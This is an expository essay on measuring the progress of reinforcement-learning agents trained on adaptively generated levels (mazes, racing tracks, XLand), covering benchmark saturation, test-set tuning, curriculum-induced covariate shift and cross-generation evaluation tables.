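Low variance also means less noise, so it may seem odd that it makes a test worse. The reason is that the differences between agents shrink faster than the noise. Designers of exams often measure skill by the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)). On that scale, a small gain d in skill raises the success rate by about p(1−p) × d, while the standard error of the success rate over n attempts is √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing the gain by the standard error gives

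d × √(n × p(1−p)).

Detecting the same small gain in skill therefore takes about 13 times as many attempts at p = 0.98 as at p = 0.5.

For a larger gain, suppose one agent has twice the odds of success of another. Their success rates could be 67% and 50%, or 99% and 98%. For the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, each agent needs about 65 attempts in the first case and about 1,160 in the second. In the second case the better agent fails half as often, which could matter a great deal for a robot, but a short test would probably miss the difference.

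A single level can become so easy that it no longer separates methods, while other levels still do. In *PACE*'s experiments, all five methods solved a maze called Crossing in 97% to 100% of attempts, so it contributed almost nothing to the comparison between them. Their success rates on another maze, Maze2, ranged from 39% to 84%.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level yet observed. They call it stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable at a low score, because the scores of better models may later become distinguishable again.

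Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²).

SE is the standard error of the difference, and the index approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. The index was at least 0.7, the paper's cutoff for a high value, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE, and it is less reliable than their ranking of the benchmarks. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so 1,000 questions count as about 32. If the best model scores 98% on a 1,000-question benchmark and the fifth scores 96%, the index is 0.80, but it would be 0.001 with the full number of questions. When they repeated the analysis with the full numbers, the ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks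 stayed in the same category out of five.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The raw trend with age was weak and not statistically significant, with 43% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The study compares different benchmarks at one time, so it can't show how fast any one of them saturated or whether a generator that changes with the agent speeds up saturation.

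*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* gives more direct evidence about generated levels, using ACCEL's mazes. The four saved versions of a student described earlier also played 20 late mazes and their ancestors. The earliest version reliably solved only mazes with few walls and short routes, while the latest solved almost all of them. All four could solve the 27th-generation maze, so a test made of mazes like it could not have separated them. But the latest version had trained on levels of this kind, so its high success rate isn't evidence of how it would do on new ones.

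### A hundred levels that miss the problem

Suppose a test consists of n levels drawn at random from a distribution q, and a student passes all of them. If the student's true failure rate under q is f, its chance of doing this is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. So if a student passes 100 levels out of 100, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3%.

This bound has two conditions. First, the levels must be independent random draws, which hand-designed mazes are not, and repeated attempts on one maze don't count as extra draws. Both the ACCEL and PACE papers gave each student 100 attempts on each of twelve mazes, which makes 1,200 attempts but only twelve levels. Even if those twelve had been random, passing all of them would only bound the failure rate at about 22%. Second, the bound applies only to q, the distribution that the levels came from.

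An invented example shows what happens when the training distribution p_t moves away from q. Switchback mazes, in which long walls force the student back and forth across the grid, make up 0.1% of q. The generator has gradually produced more of them, and they now make up 40% of p_t. The student fails every switchback maze and solves everything else.

The chance that 100 levels drawn from q include at least one switchback maze is

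1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

So more than nine times out of ten, the test contains no switchback maze and the student gets a perfect score. The table gives the student's true success rates before and after it learns to solve these mazes.

| Student | Success under q | Success under p_t |
|---|---|---|
| Fails all switchback mazes | 99.9% | 60% |
| Solves all switchback mazes | 100% | 100% |

The test result is correct, since the failure rate under q is 0.1%, well within the 3% bound. But the test is nearly useless for measuring how well the student does on its current training levels. A gain of 40 percentage points under p_t amounts to only 0.1 points under q, so the student's progress would be as easy to miss as its failure.

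A larger test helps only slowly. It would take about 3,000 levels to have a 95% chance of including at least one switchback maze. More generally, the student's failure rate under p_t is at most W times its failure rate under q, where W is the largest ratio p_t(θ)/q(θ) over all levels. Here W is about 400, so the bound from 100 passes becomes 400 × 3%, or 1,200%, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. To show that the failure rate under p_t is below 5%, the student would have to pass about 24,000 levels from q. If q contained no switchback mazes, no number of levels would be enough.

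A student can keep failing mazes that make up 40% of its training, because a generator that maximises regret picks levels the student does badly on. This may last only a while, or it may last a long time, as in the car-racing runs where PAIRED's student never caught up. If the generator's score measures regret less accurately, the student may have mastered most of its training levels, as Rutherford and colleagues found for PLR and ACCEL. Neither the coverage calculation nor the test shows which of these situations applies.

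Averages can hide rare failures in practice too. In both the small maze and single-robot JaxNav, every method solved the vast majority of the 10,000 random solvable levels that Rutherford and colleagues used, so SFL's advantage on the hardest levels barely showed in its average.

### Tuning on the test

Every method in this research has settings, such as the size of the level buffer or how often to replay old levels. Researchers often choose them by trying many combinations and keeping the one whose students score best on some set of levels. If that set is also the test set, the final score will be too high.

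Suppose 20 combinations all have a true success rate of 70%, and luck moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, and the best of 200 would score about 84%. On new levels, either winner would fall back to 70%. In practice, combinations differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine, but the measured score alone doesn't show how much.

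*PACE* is a recent example. According to its appendix, it chose its settings on the standard set of twelve human-designed mazes, searching over 6 buffer sizes, 5 replay rates and 7 values of a parameter that controls how strongly replay favours high scores. A full grid of these would have 210 combinations. Its main results also come from twelve human-designed mazes, apparently the same ones. The paper calls these mazes held-out, and the agent did not train on them, but they were apparently used to choose the settings.

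The method's advantage may still be real. In randomly generated mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, much larger than its training mazes, its students succeeded in 72% of attempts, more than students trained with any other method tested. The only maze of this type among the twelve used for tuning was smaller, so tuning is less likely to explain this result.

When a method is tuned on the evaluation set, the effect on a comparison depends on which method benefited. Beukman and colleagues tuned robust PLR on their evaluation mazes, then reused most of its settings for their own method, ReMiDi. This probably inflated robust PLR's scores but, if anything, made the comparison harder for ReMiDi.

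Keeping a separate set for tuning avoids the problem. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), which varies both the task and the level, generated 300 problems for this purpose alone. It took five samples for each combination of the number of rooms, objects and task steps, and checked that the problems could be solved. Dennis and colleagues also used separate validation mazes in 2020, so the habit of tuning on the twelve mazes is convenient but not necessary.

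When the generator adapts, the buffer size and replay rate help determine which levels the student practises on, so choosing them by test score can also make the training levels more like the test mazes. The score would then rise partly because the student had practised on similar levels. That is useful if the test mazes represent the real task, but it makes them poorer evidence of how the student would do on unfamiliar levels.

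Hiding the test from developers should reduce this kind of selection. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Saturation is also a different problem from inflated scores.

### Skills the authors left out

The twelve standard mazes include rooms, corridors, crossings and labyrinths. In all of them, the student has to reach a goal among walls that don't move. Results on these mazes can show a lot about how well a student navigates, but nothing about whether it can fetch a key or get through a door before it closes. Adding more mazes of the same kind would not test these skills.

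These gaps in the test set are harmless while the training levels have the same limits, but they matter once the generator can vary the task or write new rules in code. A student might then spend most of its training on timed doors without any change in its score on the twelve test mazes.

The choice of levels can also affect which method appears best. In the *PACE* experiments, ACCEL solved 93% of attempts in a maze called 16Rooms, compared with 52% for robust PLR. In a variant called 16RoomsFD, robust PLR solved 97% and ACCEL 69%. Results varied widely between the ten runs of each method, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, testing on only one of these mazes would have given a misleading comparison of the two methods.

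Rutherford and colleagues criticise hand-designed levels as arbitrary for this reason, but concede that these levels show how agents perform on tasks relevant to people. Sampling levels at random from the level space removes the influence of the designer's taste in layouts, although it can't add tasks that the space doesn't contain.

A test's scoring can also leave something out. JaxNav's training reward includes a small penalty for every step where the robot is within 0.4 metres of an obstacle. The success rate leaves out this penalty, so a robot that passes close to every obstacle can score as well as one that keeps its distance. The omission probably mattered little in these experiments, because success rate and total reward were strongly correlated. It could matter more if a generator began to favour narrow passages.

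### The case for leaving the test alone

Much of the argument so far applies only when we want to know how the student does on its current training levels, and often we care about a specific job instead. A company that needs a robot for one warehouse cares about the bins in that warehouse. It can draw 300 of them at random, test the robot on each, and estimate the average of U(π, θ) over q, where q now describes the real job. This calculation doesn't use the training distribution, so if the robot passes all 300 tests, its failure rate in that warehouse is below about 1% with 95% confidence, whatever bins the generator is producing by then.

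The same reasoning changes how we should judge the switchback example. Suppose only one in a thousand of the mazes the student meets in use contains a switchback. A student that fails all of those but solves the rest still succeeds 99.9% of the time. The generator chose the 40% share because it was useful for training, so the share doesn't measure how common switchbacks are in use. A test with 40% switchback mazes would score the student at 60%, far below its success rate in use.

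Even saturation may be good news here. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a benchmark validly measures a clearly defined task, scores near the ceiling can mean that models have mastered it. The warehouse can then stop looking for a better robot, even if the test scores no longer show which one is best.

I find this argument convincing when the real task is known and stable. But UED, as Jiang defines it, starts without target tasks, and its usual purpose is to prepare students for conditions that nobody has listed. The twelve standard mazes don't come from a real job either. An average can also be the wrong measure. If failing in a switchback maze destroyed the robot, one failure in a thousand attempts might be far too often.

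A separate argument for fixed levels concerns comparison over time. Write U(π, p) for a student's average return over levels drawn from p. Between two dates, the training return changes by

U(π₂, p₂) − U(π₁, p₁) = [U(π₂, p₂) − U(π₁, p₂)] + [U(π₁, p₂) − U(π₁, p₁)].

The left bracket is the change in the student, measured on the new levels, and the right bracket is the change in the levels, measured with the old student. A training curve shows only their sum. On a fixed test, p₁ and p₂ are the same, so the right bracket is zero and only the change in the student remains.

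Unchanged levels are especially useful for detecting forgetting. A student can get worse at levels it no longer practises, which *PACE* gives as a reason for occasionally replaying long-unused levels. If the generator stops producing open floors and the student slowly forgets how to cross them, its return on corridor mazes may not change, so researchers would have to test it on open floors again to notice.

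A high training return can be misleading, as ACCEL's results in the small lava grid show. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that ACCEL's students earned a nearly perfect return on their own training levels. On fixed kinds of test level, where the maximum score was 1, they averaged 0.49 with 10 lava tiles, 0.35 with 20, and 0.05 on a human-designed crossing. ACCEL still matched or beat every other method on these tests.

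Dropping an old test also makes comparison harder when other people still use it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of the strongest language models have stopped reporting scores on two saturated tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems). GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for example, have no reported score on either. The paper adds that developers may have other reasons to omit a score, such as cost or marketing. Indian models' best reported results are on these two tests, so readers can no longer compare those results with scores from the strongest models.

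### When the curriculum teaches the wrong odds

The strongest reason to keep a fixed test is that the new training distribution may be flawed. A student can learn something false from it, and a test that changed with the training distribution would contain the same mistake.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes one such fault, called curriculum-induced covariate shift. Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a learner trains on and those it receives later. It does harm when a level contains facts the student can't discover before it has to act. The student then has to rely on how likely each possibility is, and a curriculum that changes how often each one occurs also changes the probabilities the student learns.

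Let P̄(θ) be the real probability of level θ, and let τ be everything the student has observed and done so far. The value of following policy π from that point is proportional to

Σ_θ P̄(θ) × P(τ | θ) × V(π | τ, θ),

where P(τ | θ) is the probability of that history in level θ, and V is the return the student can expect from there. Training on a curriculum replaces P̄ with the curriculum's own probabilities. If only one level fits the history, the sum has a single term, and changing its weight doesn't affect which policy is best. If several levels fit, the weights can determine which policy is best.

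The harm therefore depends on what the student can find out. Practising mostly on icy roads may harm a driver who can't see the ice, because that driver has to choose a speed based on how common ice is, but it doesn't harm a driver who can see it. This analysis also assumes that every level that can occur in reality can occur in the curriculum. If the curriculum leaves out a kind of level, the student may do badly there simply from lack of practice.

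Jiang and colleagues built a small game in which the right choice depends entirely on the odds. The student goes through up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors between them, and in the last room eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct in each level, and nothing shows which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. In reality, the apple is correct 70% of the time, so the average returns are

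- always eating the apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1
- always eating the banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.

The banana is the better choice unless the apple is correct more than 10/13 (about 77%) of the time. If a curriculum made the apple correct in 90% of the training levels, the average returns there would be 2.7 for the apple and 1.0 for the banana, so the student would learn to eat the apple. That policy is right for the training levels, but in reality it gives up 30% of the available return.

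A method that seeks high regret behaves less steadily than this. While the student eats bananas, its regret is highest in levels where the apple is correct, and this reverses once it switches to apples. In the experiment, the odds under robust PLR swung rapidly, and its students did worst of all. Domain randomization kept the right odds, but its students had trouble getting through the rooms and levelled off at a return of about 1. The best students came from naive grounding, a version of robust PLR that chose the rooms but kept the fruit at its real odds.

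They then tested a car on Formula 1 tracks with invisible black ice, on which it can neither accelerate nor brake. The proportion of ice varied by track and averaged about 6%. Robust PLR gave its students less ice than domain randomization did, although the paper's introduction warns that a curriculum could concentrate on ice and produce a driver that is too cautious. The researchers suggest that this happened because ice-free tracks allow higher returns, and so also higher regret.

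The table gives the average return over ten runs of each method. It includes SAMPLR, the researchers' own method, which is described below.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real mix, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

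On the real mix, robust PLR had the lowest average. Its gap to domain randomization is within the noise, but its gap to naive grounding is more than three standard errors. The comparison with naive grounding is also more informative, because the two methods differ only in whether the curriculum controls the ice. Letting the curriculum control it made the students worse at their intended task.

Researchers could easily have missed this without a fixed test. The training tracks had too little ice, so a student could do well on them and still be badly prepared. Updating the test tracks to match the training distribution would have removed the ice that exposed the problem.

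SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the student learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion, then redraws the ice according to the real odds, given what has happened so far. The student learns from the outcome in this second simulator, so it gets practice in rare situations without learning that they are common. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any state and knowledge of the real odds. In the experiment, the researchers had set the odds themselves.

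The same table also shows a limit of fixed tests. Naive grounding and SAMPLR are practically tied on the real mix of ice, at 618 and 616, but SAMPLR is far ahead on tracks with 40% ice. Only about one track in 2,100 is that icy in the real mix, so a test of 100 random tracks would have less than a 5% chance of including one. A difference this rare hardly matters on average, which is a fair defense of fixed tests, but how much it matters to the car's owner depends on how much harm leaving the road causes.

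The test is also limited by how well its designers know the real odds. If winters became much icier, the old test tracks would favour drivers suited to the old climate. The test would have gone stale because the world changed, even if the training distribution stayed the same.

### Which claims a fixed score supports

Suppose a student's score on a fixed test rises from 60% to 85% while the generator moves from open floors to corridors. If nobody used the test for tuning, and the gain is larger than the noise, the student has become better at the test levels. If those levels were drawn at random from a distribution, the student has also become better at levels from that distribution in general. This shows improvement at the tasks the student is meant to do only if the distribution represents them. None of these conclusions depends on which levels the generator now produces.

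If the score later stays at 98% for a month, the student may still have learned something in that time, such as how to solve every switchback maze. The score also doesn't show that the student can handle its current training levels or has any skill the test leaves out. Unless the test is very large, the score is only weak evidence that the student is better than another with 97%.

A fall from 98% to 80% is more informative. The student has lost some ability it had before, even if its training return is rising. The cause may be forgetting or a fault in the curriculum, or the generator may have traded some performance on these levels for better performance elsewhere. The score doesn't show which of these happened, but it gives researchers a reason to investigate the cause.

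Failures also remain informative when the claim is about every level. PAIRED guarantees, for example, that under certain conditions a student at equilibrium succeeds on every solvable level in the level space Θ. No number of passes on a fixed test could establish that a particular student does so. A single solvable maze from Θ that the student reliably fails is enough to refute it, whether the maze was drawn at random or designed by a person, and however much the generator has changed since.

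## What happened to the test levels this research used?

Researchers still use some of the mazes from the 2020 PAIRED study, so scores on those mazes show how one fixed test set has aged. Two of them, Labyrinth and Maze, were the hardest for the first students. Labyrinth is a spiral that the student has to walk all the way through. Maze branches like a tree, so the student has to back out of dead ends.

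### Labyrinth and Maze from 2020 to 2022

The table gives results for both mazes from three studies: the original one by Dennis and colleagues, the 2021 replay study by Jiang and colleagues, and *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, which introduced ACCEL in 2022. The 2021 figures are average returns, which are lower than success rates because a student that reaches the goal after a fifth of the allowed time earns only 0.8.

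| Method | 2020, success: Labyrinth | 2020, success: Maze | 2021, return: Labyrinth | 2021, return: Maze | 2022, success: Labyrinth | 2022, success: Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 45% | 43% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% | 0.3 | 0.0 | 45% | 2% |
| Robust PLR | | | 0.5 | 0.6 | 55% | 54% |
| ACCEL, random first levels | | | | | 97% | 52% |
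| ACCEL, empty first levels | | | | | 86% | 72% |

The best score on Maze rose from 18% to 72% in two years. Better generators probably don't explain the whole increase, because domain randomization rose from 0% to 43% over the same period while still placing walls at random.

The studies also differed in other ways. The 2020 students received a 5-by-5 patch of the grid, while the later ones received a 7-by-7 patch, which has almost twice as many tiles. Training lasted 3 billion steps for PAIRED in 2020, 250 million in the 2021 comparison, and about 370 million for ACCEL's students. The first study ran only fifty trials per maze, so the 18% was nine successes. The later studies used 100 attempts per student. The test list also grew to eight mazes in 2021 and twelve in 2022.

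The ACCEL study takes its PAIRED results from the 2021 study, yet it reports a 53% success rate for PAIRED on a maze called 16Rooms2, where the 2021 table lists an average return of 0.0. The same runs could produce both figures only if nearly every success came at the last moment, so the figures probably come from different runs.

The number of walls probably mattered most. Jiang and colleagues point out that in 2020 domain randomization could place only 25 pieces of wall, while PAIRED's adversary could place 50. When they gave both methods 50, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. This considerably weakens the 2020 result, because some of PAIRED's lead in Labyrinth and Maze may have come from having more pieces rather than from arranging them better. Dennis was a lead author of both studies, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group.

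### A test that random mazes could pass

The 50-piece runs also produced the clearest case of saturation in this literature. After about 500 million steps, students trained by domain randomization and by every replay method succeeded on nearly every attempt in most of the test mazes. The methods did not clearly differ on the two exceptions, Maze and the procedurally generated PerfectMaze. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the setting was too easy for comparing methods and ran their main experiments with 25 pieces instead.

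So the researchers kept the test and made the training levels poorer. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, since it shows which one copes best when good levels are rare. But it is a strange way to get a good maze-solver, because a student trained on random mazes with 50 pieces would have done nearly as well as any other. The domain randomization results also confirm that a test can saturate without a generator that changes with the agent.

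The 2022 study returned to using more walls, up to 60 pieces per maze, but domain randomization averaged only 62% over the twelve mazes. Its generator picked a number of pieces between 0 and 60, so half of its mazes had about 30 or fewer. Its students also trained for less time than those in the 500-million-step runs.

ACCEL's interquartile mean solve rate in that study approached 100%, while robust PLR's stayed below 80%. Five students on twelve mazes produce sixty scores, and the interquartile mean drops the fifteen lowest and fifteen highest before averaging the rest. This limits the effect of a few unusual runs, but a method can fail completely in a quarter of cases and still score 100%. ACCEL's plain average was 90% when it started from empty rooms and 88% when it started from random mazes, compared with 71% for robust PLR.

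Some mazes were therefore closer to being fully solved than others. In 16Rooms, domain randomization solved 87% of attempts, robust PLR 95% and ACCEL 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. Maze left plenty of room, but its results varied widely between students. ACCEL solved 72% of attempts there, with a standard error of 24 points. With only five students, an error that large means that some solved Maze almost every time and others almost never, so the average describes hardly any of them. Domain randomization solved 43%, with an error of 23 points. Scores on Maze did separate good students from bad ones, but five students per method were too few to tell the methods apart.

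None of this looks like a coverage problem. ACCEL's later mazes had more walls and longer routes, which made them more like the hand-drawn test mazes, and test scores rose.

### When test mazes become tuning mazes

The 2020 study kept its validation mazes separate from its test mazes. A year later, Jiang and colleagues chose their settings by average return on 16Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, the three hard test mazes of 2020, and also included all three in their reported results. The ACCEL study did the same with the same three mazes, and both teams disclose this in their appendices. *PACE*, as described earlier, apparently tuned on all twelve mazes.

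The studies published scores for each maze, so readers can check whether tuning on some of the mazes inflated the results. If tuning raised a method's scores this way, its lead should be larger on those mazes.

| Comparison | Lead on tuning levels | Lead on other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR over domain randomization, 2021 mazes (return) | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| ACCEL over robust PLR, 2022 mazes (success) | 18 points | 20 points |
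| Robust PLR over domain randomization, racing tracks (return) | 206 | 186 |

The leads are about the same in both columns, with differences well within the noise. Two of the "other" mazes in the first row, Labyrinth2 and Maze2, are close variants of tuning mazes (Labyrinth2 is Labyrinth rotated), so they are not fully independent. The lead is 0.20 on the two procedurally generated kinds in that row. Selection happened, but it explains little of the reported progress. The searches were also small. For ACCEL in mazes, the researchers tried two replay rates and two ways of editing.

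This check can't detect selection that happens before publication. If researchers drop ideas because they fail on Labyrinth, the published methods are the ones that suit mazes of this type.

### Larger mazes, racing tracks and obstacle courses

One response to rising scores was to make the same task bigger. The ACCEL study trained its students only on 15 by 15 grids with 250 steps, then tested them on generated mazes of 51 by 51 tiles with more than 5,000 steps allowed. ACCEL's students succeeded in 53% of attempts and robust PLR's in 25%, while the other methods failed. At 101 by 101 tiles, ACCEL's success rate fell to 7% or 8%, depending on the levels it started with, and robust PLR and domain randomization each got 4%.

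These mazes restored the room for improvement that 16Rooms had lost, but they may not test anything new. The successful students roughly followed the left-hand rule, which means keeping one hand on the wall until the goal appears. That rule works in a maze of any size if all the walls are connected, so a bigger maze mainly tests how long a student can follow it without a mistake. A 101-tile maze has about four times the area of a 51-tile one. A student with an independent 53% chance of getting through each quarter would finish 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the time, which matches ACCEL's result. The match may be luck, since the same calculation gives 0.4% for robust PLR, whose students finished 4% of the time. Still, enlarging the maze seems to address saturation but not the gap in content.

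The racing tracks were a bigger departure. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt 20 real Formula 1 circuits in their car-racing game. The training generator's 12 control points can't reproduce any of them, so every test track lies outside the level space. The circuits were also designed to challenge professional drivers, so the researchers' taste had little influence beyond the choice of circuits.

A full lap earns 1,000 points, minus 0.1 for every time step. Robust PLR averaged 534, the original PLR 408, domain randomization 341 and PAIRED 19. The test was far from saturated. It also reversed an earlier result, since PAIRED had beaten domain randomization on the 2020 mazes but scored far lower here. Judging the two methods only on the mazes would have led to the wrong expectation about cars, and the maze scores did not reveal this gap in content.

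Fixed tracks also let Jiang and colleagues score an agent that they lacked the compute to train themselves. They downloaded AttentionAgent, a driver that other researchers had already published and had trained for 8.2 billion steps with a population of 256 agents. On the same 20 circuits, it averaged 477. Robust PLR has the higher average, but each agent won on ten tracks. A few very low scores, such as −192 on the American circuit, pull down AttentionAgent's average. The tie is only suggestive, because AttentionAgent's scores come from a single training run.

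For the two-legged walker, the ACCEL study used four courses with one kind of obstacle each (stumps, gaps, stairs or rough ground), plus the standard basic and Hardcore courses. The basic course was saturated, since ACCEL, robust PLR and a third curriculum method, ALP-GMM, all averaged above 300, the score that counts as solved. The single-obstacle courses were more useful because they showed where a student was weak. When training varied all eight terrain parameters, ACCEL scored 249 on rough ground but only 92 on stairs.

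On the Hardcore course, ACCEL averaged 236, and no student met the usual standard of 300 over 100 attempts. The researchers then trained an identical student on the Hardcore course alone for a billion steps, and it reached 239. A new curriculum could therefore hardly have raised ACCEL's score, even though it was about 60 points below the standard. The limit probably lay in the learning algorithm or the student's small network. Good methods would bunch together just below 240, which would be easy to mistake for saturation from the scores alone, but a better learner might help here where a harder course would not.

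### XLand and the trouble with averages

At DeepMind, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues faced the same problems on a far larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Their environment, XLand, is a simulated 3D world in which up to three players move around, carry objects, and freeze objects or tag each other. A task combines a landscape, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. Goals consist of simple relations such as being near, seeing or holding something. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player tries to see the other, who tries not to be seen.

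The system generated training tasks in response to the agents' performance and kept changing the rule for generating them. It trained several generations of agents, each learning partly from the one before. The researchers tested these agents on held-out tasks, some of them far outside the training distribution, such as versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. One agent had played 700,000 different games in training, but never capture the flag. The researchers also wrote probe tasks by hand to study particular behaviours, such as using objects as tools or cooperating.

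Average return would have been a poor summary of all this, because the highest possible score differs enormously between tasks. Each game lasts 900 time steps, and a player earns one point for each step in which its goal is met. Suppose one agent earns 800 points in an easy game and 20 in a hard one, where 20 is the best possible score, and its successor earns 850 and 0. The average rises from 410 to 425, even though the new agent fails the hard game completely.

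Stooke and colleagues therefore normalize the scores against what agents have achieved on each task. If 850 and 20 are the reference scores in the example, the average falls from 0.97 to 0.5, which reflects the change more fairly. But the average can still hide failures. An agent that gets 0.5 on every task has the same average as one that gets 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The tenth percentile, the score an agent meets or exceeds on 90% of tasks, is 0.5 for the first agent and 0 for the second. Stooke and colleagues track a range of percentiles and try to improve all of them, so that a gain on some tasks can't make up for a collapse on others.

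The researchers also redefine the normalized percentiles with each generation, as the best performance on the tasks improves. An unchanged agent can therefore get a lower score later because other agents have improved. To compare generations, researchers have to rescore the old agents with the new reference values, so they need to keep both the agents and the tasks.

The study's best-known result is that the final XLand agent earned some reward on every evaluation task that a human could solve. No later agent can beat that result, so counting the tasks on which an agent earns any reward can no longer show progress. The test levels themselves had not saturated, because agents could still score higher on them. When the researchers trained agents on a new task for another 100 million steps, about half an hour of computing, performance often rose drastically.

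A goal in XLand depends only on the present state of the world, so no game can directly reward a player for doing two things in a particular order. This restriction applies to held-out games as well as training games, and adding more held-out games would not remove it.

A follow-up study, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), tested its agent, AdA, on 1,000 held-out tasks. The researchers sampled them from the same distribution as the training games, rejected any game that also appeared in training, and used landscapes the agent had not seen. To get a reference score for each task, they trained a copy of AdA further on the test tasks. They too avoided an average, because they wanted to cover many tasks rather than focus on a few outliers. They report that their results held for a range of percentiles.

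Rejecting duplicates guards well against memorised games, but 1,000 random tasks can still miss a rare kind of game that a curriculum comes to use often, just as 100 random mazes can miss the switchbacks.

Unlike the maze studies, AdA's test gives the agent several tries at each task and counts only the last one. The researchers tested it with up to 13 tries per task, including two settings, 8 and 13, not used in training. If the score rises with more tries, the agent is learning within the task, which a single attempt at a maze cannot show.

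### The test levels of 2025 and 2026

The old mazes are still in use. *PACE* reports results on twelve human-designed mazes in 2026, and comparing its scores with those of 2022 gives odd results, assuming that mazes with the same names are the same.

| Maze | 2022 study | *PACE*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 57% (domain randomization) to 92% (ACCEL) | 97% to 100%, all methods |
| 16Rooms, robust PLR | 95% | 52% |
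| 16Rooms, ACCEL | 100% | 93% |
| Maze2, best method | 100% | 84% |
| Generated 51 × 51, best method | 53% | 72% |

Crossing is now saturated, and the large generated mazes are approaching saturation. But robust PLR's success rate in 16Rooms was 43 points lower in 2026 than in 2022, although the maze was no harder. The most likely reasons are differences in code, training time and settings, and the large variation between runs. Scores on the same maze are comparable only when the students' training is comparable. Most of these mazes still distinguish between methods within a single study, but a score of 84% in one study doesn't show that a method is worse than one that scored 100% in another study four years earlier.

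Other recent work has moved to different tests. The held-out terrain in the 2026 benchmark of four-legged robots is far from saturated, with success rates below 60% on the three robots described earlier. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* and XLand-MiniGrid vary the task as well as the level, an idea XLand-MiniGrid takes from XLand. Craftax is a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters in generated worlds. Kinetix is a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles built from shapes, joints and motors.

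These suites address the gap in content most directly, since a student that can only follow walls will make little progress in any of them. They can still have the other problems. Kinetix, for instance, comes with hand-designed test levels, and researchers who tune on those levels will repeat what happened to Labyrinth and Maze in 2021.

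## How can progress be measured when the tasks keep changing?

A training curve reflects changes in both the student and its levels, and a fixed test can leave out the kinds of levels the generator has started to produce. Researchers can partly solve this problem by saving a copy of the student and a sample of its training levels at regular intervals, then running every saved student on every saved set of levels.

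The table below does this for three invented runs, with success rates in percent. The bold figures are the students' scores on the levels from their own month, the only scores that a training curve shows.

| Run | Student saved in | January levels | February levels | March levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving student | January | **60** | 30 | 10 |
| | February | 85 | **60** | 35 |
| | March | 95 | 85 | **60** |
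| Easier levels | January | **40** | 60 | 80 |
| | February | 40 | **60** | 80 |
| | March | 40 | 60 | **80** |
| Cycle | January | **60** | 20 | 90 |
| | February | 90 | **60** | 20 |
| | March | 20 | 90 | **60** |

In the run with easier levels, the training score doubles from 40% to 80%, but the student has learned nothing, since all three students score the same on any given set. The improving student's training score stays at 60%, although its success on the January levels rises from 60% to 95%. The cycling run's training score is also flat. Each student in that run solves 90% of the previous month's levels, compared with 60% for the previous student, yet the March student solves only 20% of the January levels.

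Each column uses the same levels and each row the same student, so changes down a column come from the student and changes along a row come from the levels. However, a row shows how hard the levels are only for that one student. In the cycling run, the January student scores 20% on the February levels and 90% on the March levels, while the February student scores 60% and then 20%, so no ranking of the sets by difficulty would fit both students.

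The figures below the diagonal show whether a student can still solve old levels, and those above it show whether new levels were really too hard for the older students. Wang and colleagues were filling in this kind of table when they ran POET's walkers on 80 solved courses, as described earlier.

Filling in such a table takes little compute compared with training. Testing twenty saved students on twenty sets of 100 levels, with ten attempts per level, takes 400,000 episodes, less than 0.2% of the maximum for an original POET run. But the number of cells grows with the square of the number of saved students, and the old levels and students must still run in the current version of the simulator.

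### Tracking the Red Queen

Researchers in coevolution faced this problem decades ago, because their programs evolve two populations against each other, such as pursuers and evaders. If both improve at the same rate, the share of chases that end in capture stays flat. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

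In "Tracking the Red Queen" (1995), Cliff and Miller proposed a way to detect hidden progress, the "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponent" (CIAO) plot. The best individual from each generation of one population plays the best opponent from the same generation and from every earlier one, and the scores determine the shading of a grid. The grid corresponds to the diagonal of the table above and everything below it.

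Steady progress should produce a smooth change of shade, because older opponents lose more heavily. A regular cycle should produce diagonal bands, because an individual beats recent opponents but loses to those from a few generations earlier, just as the March student fails on the January levels.

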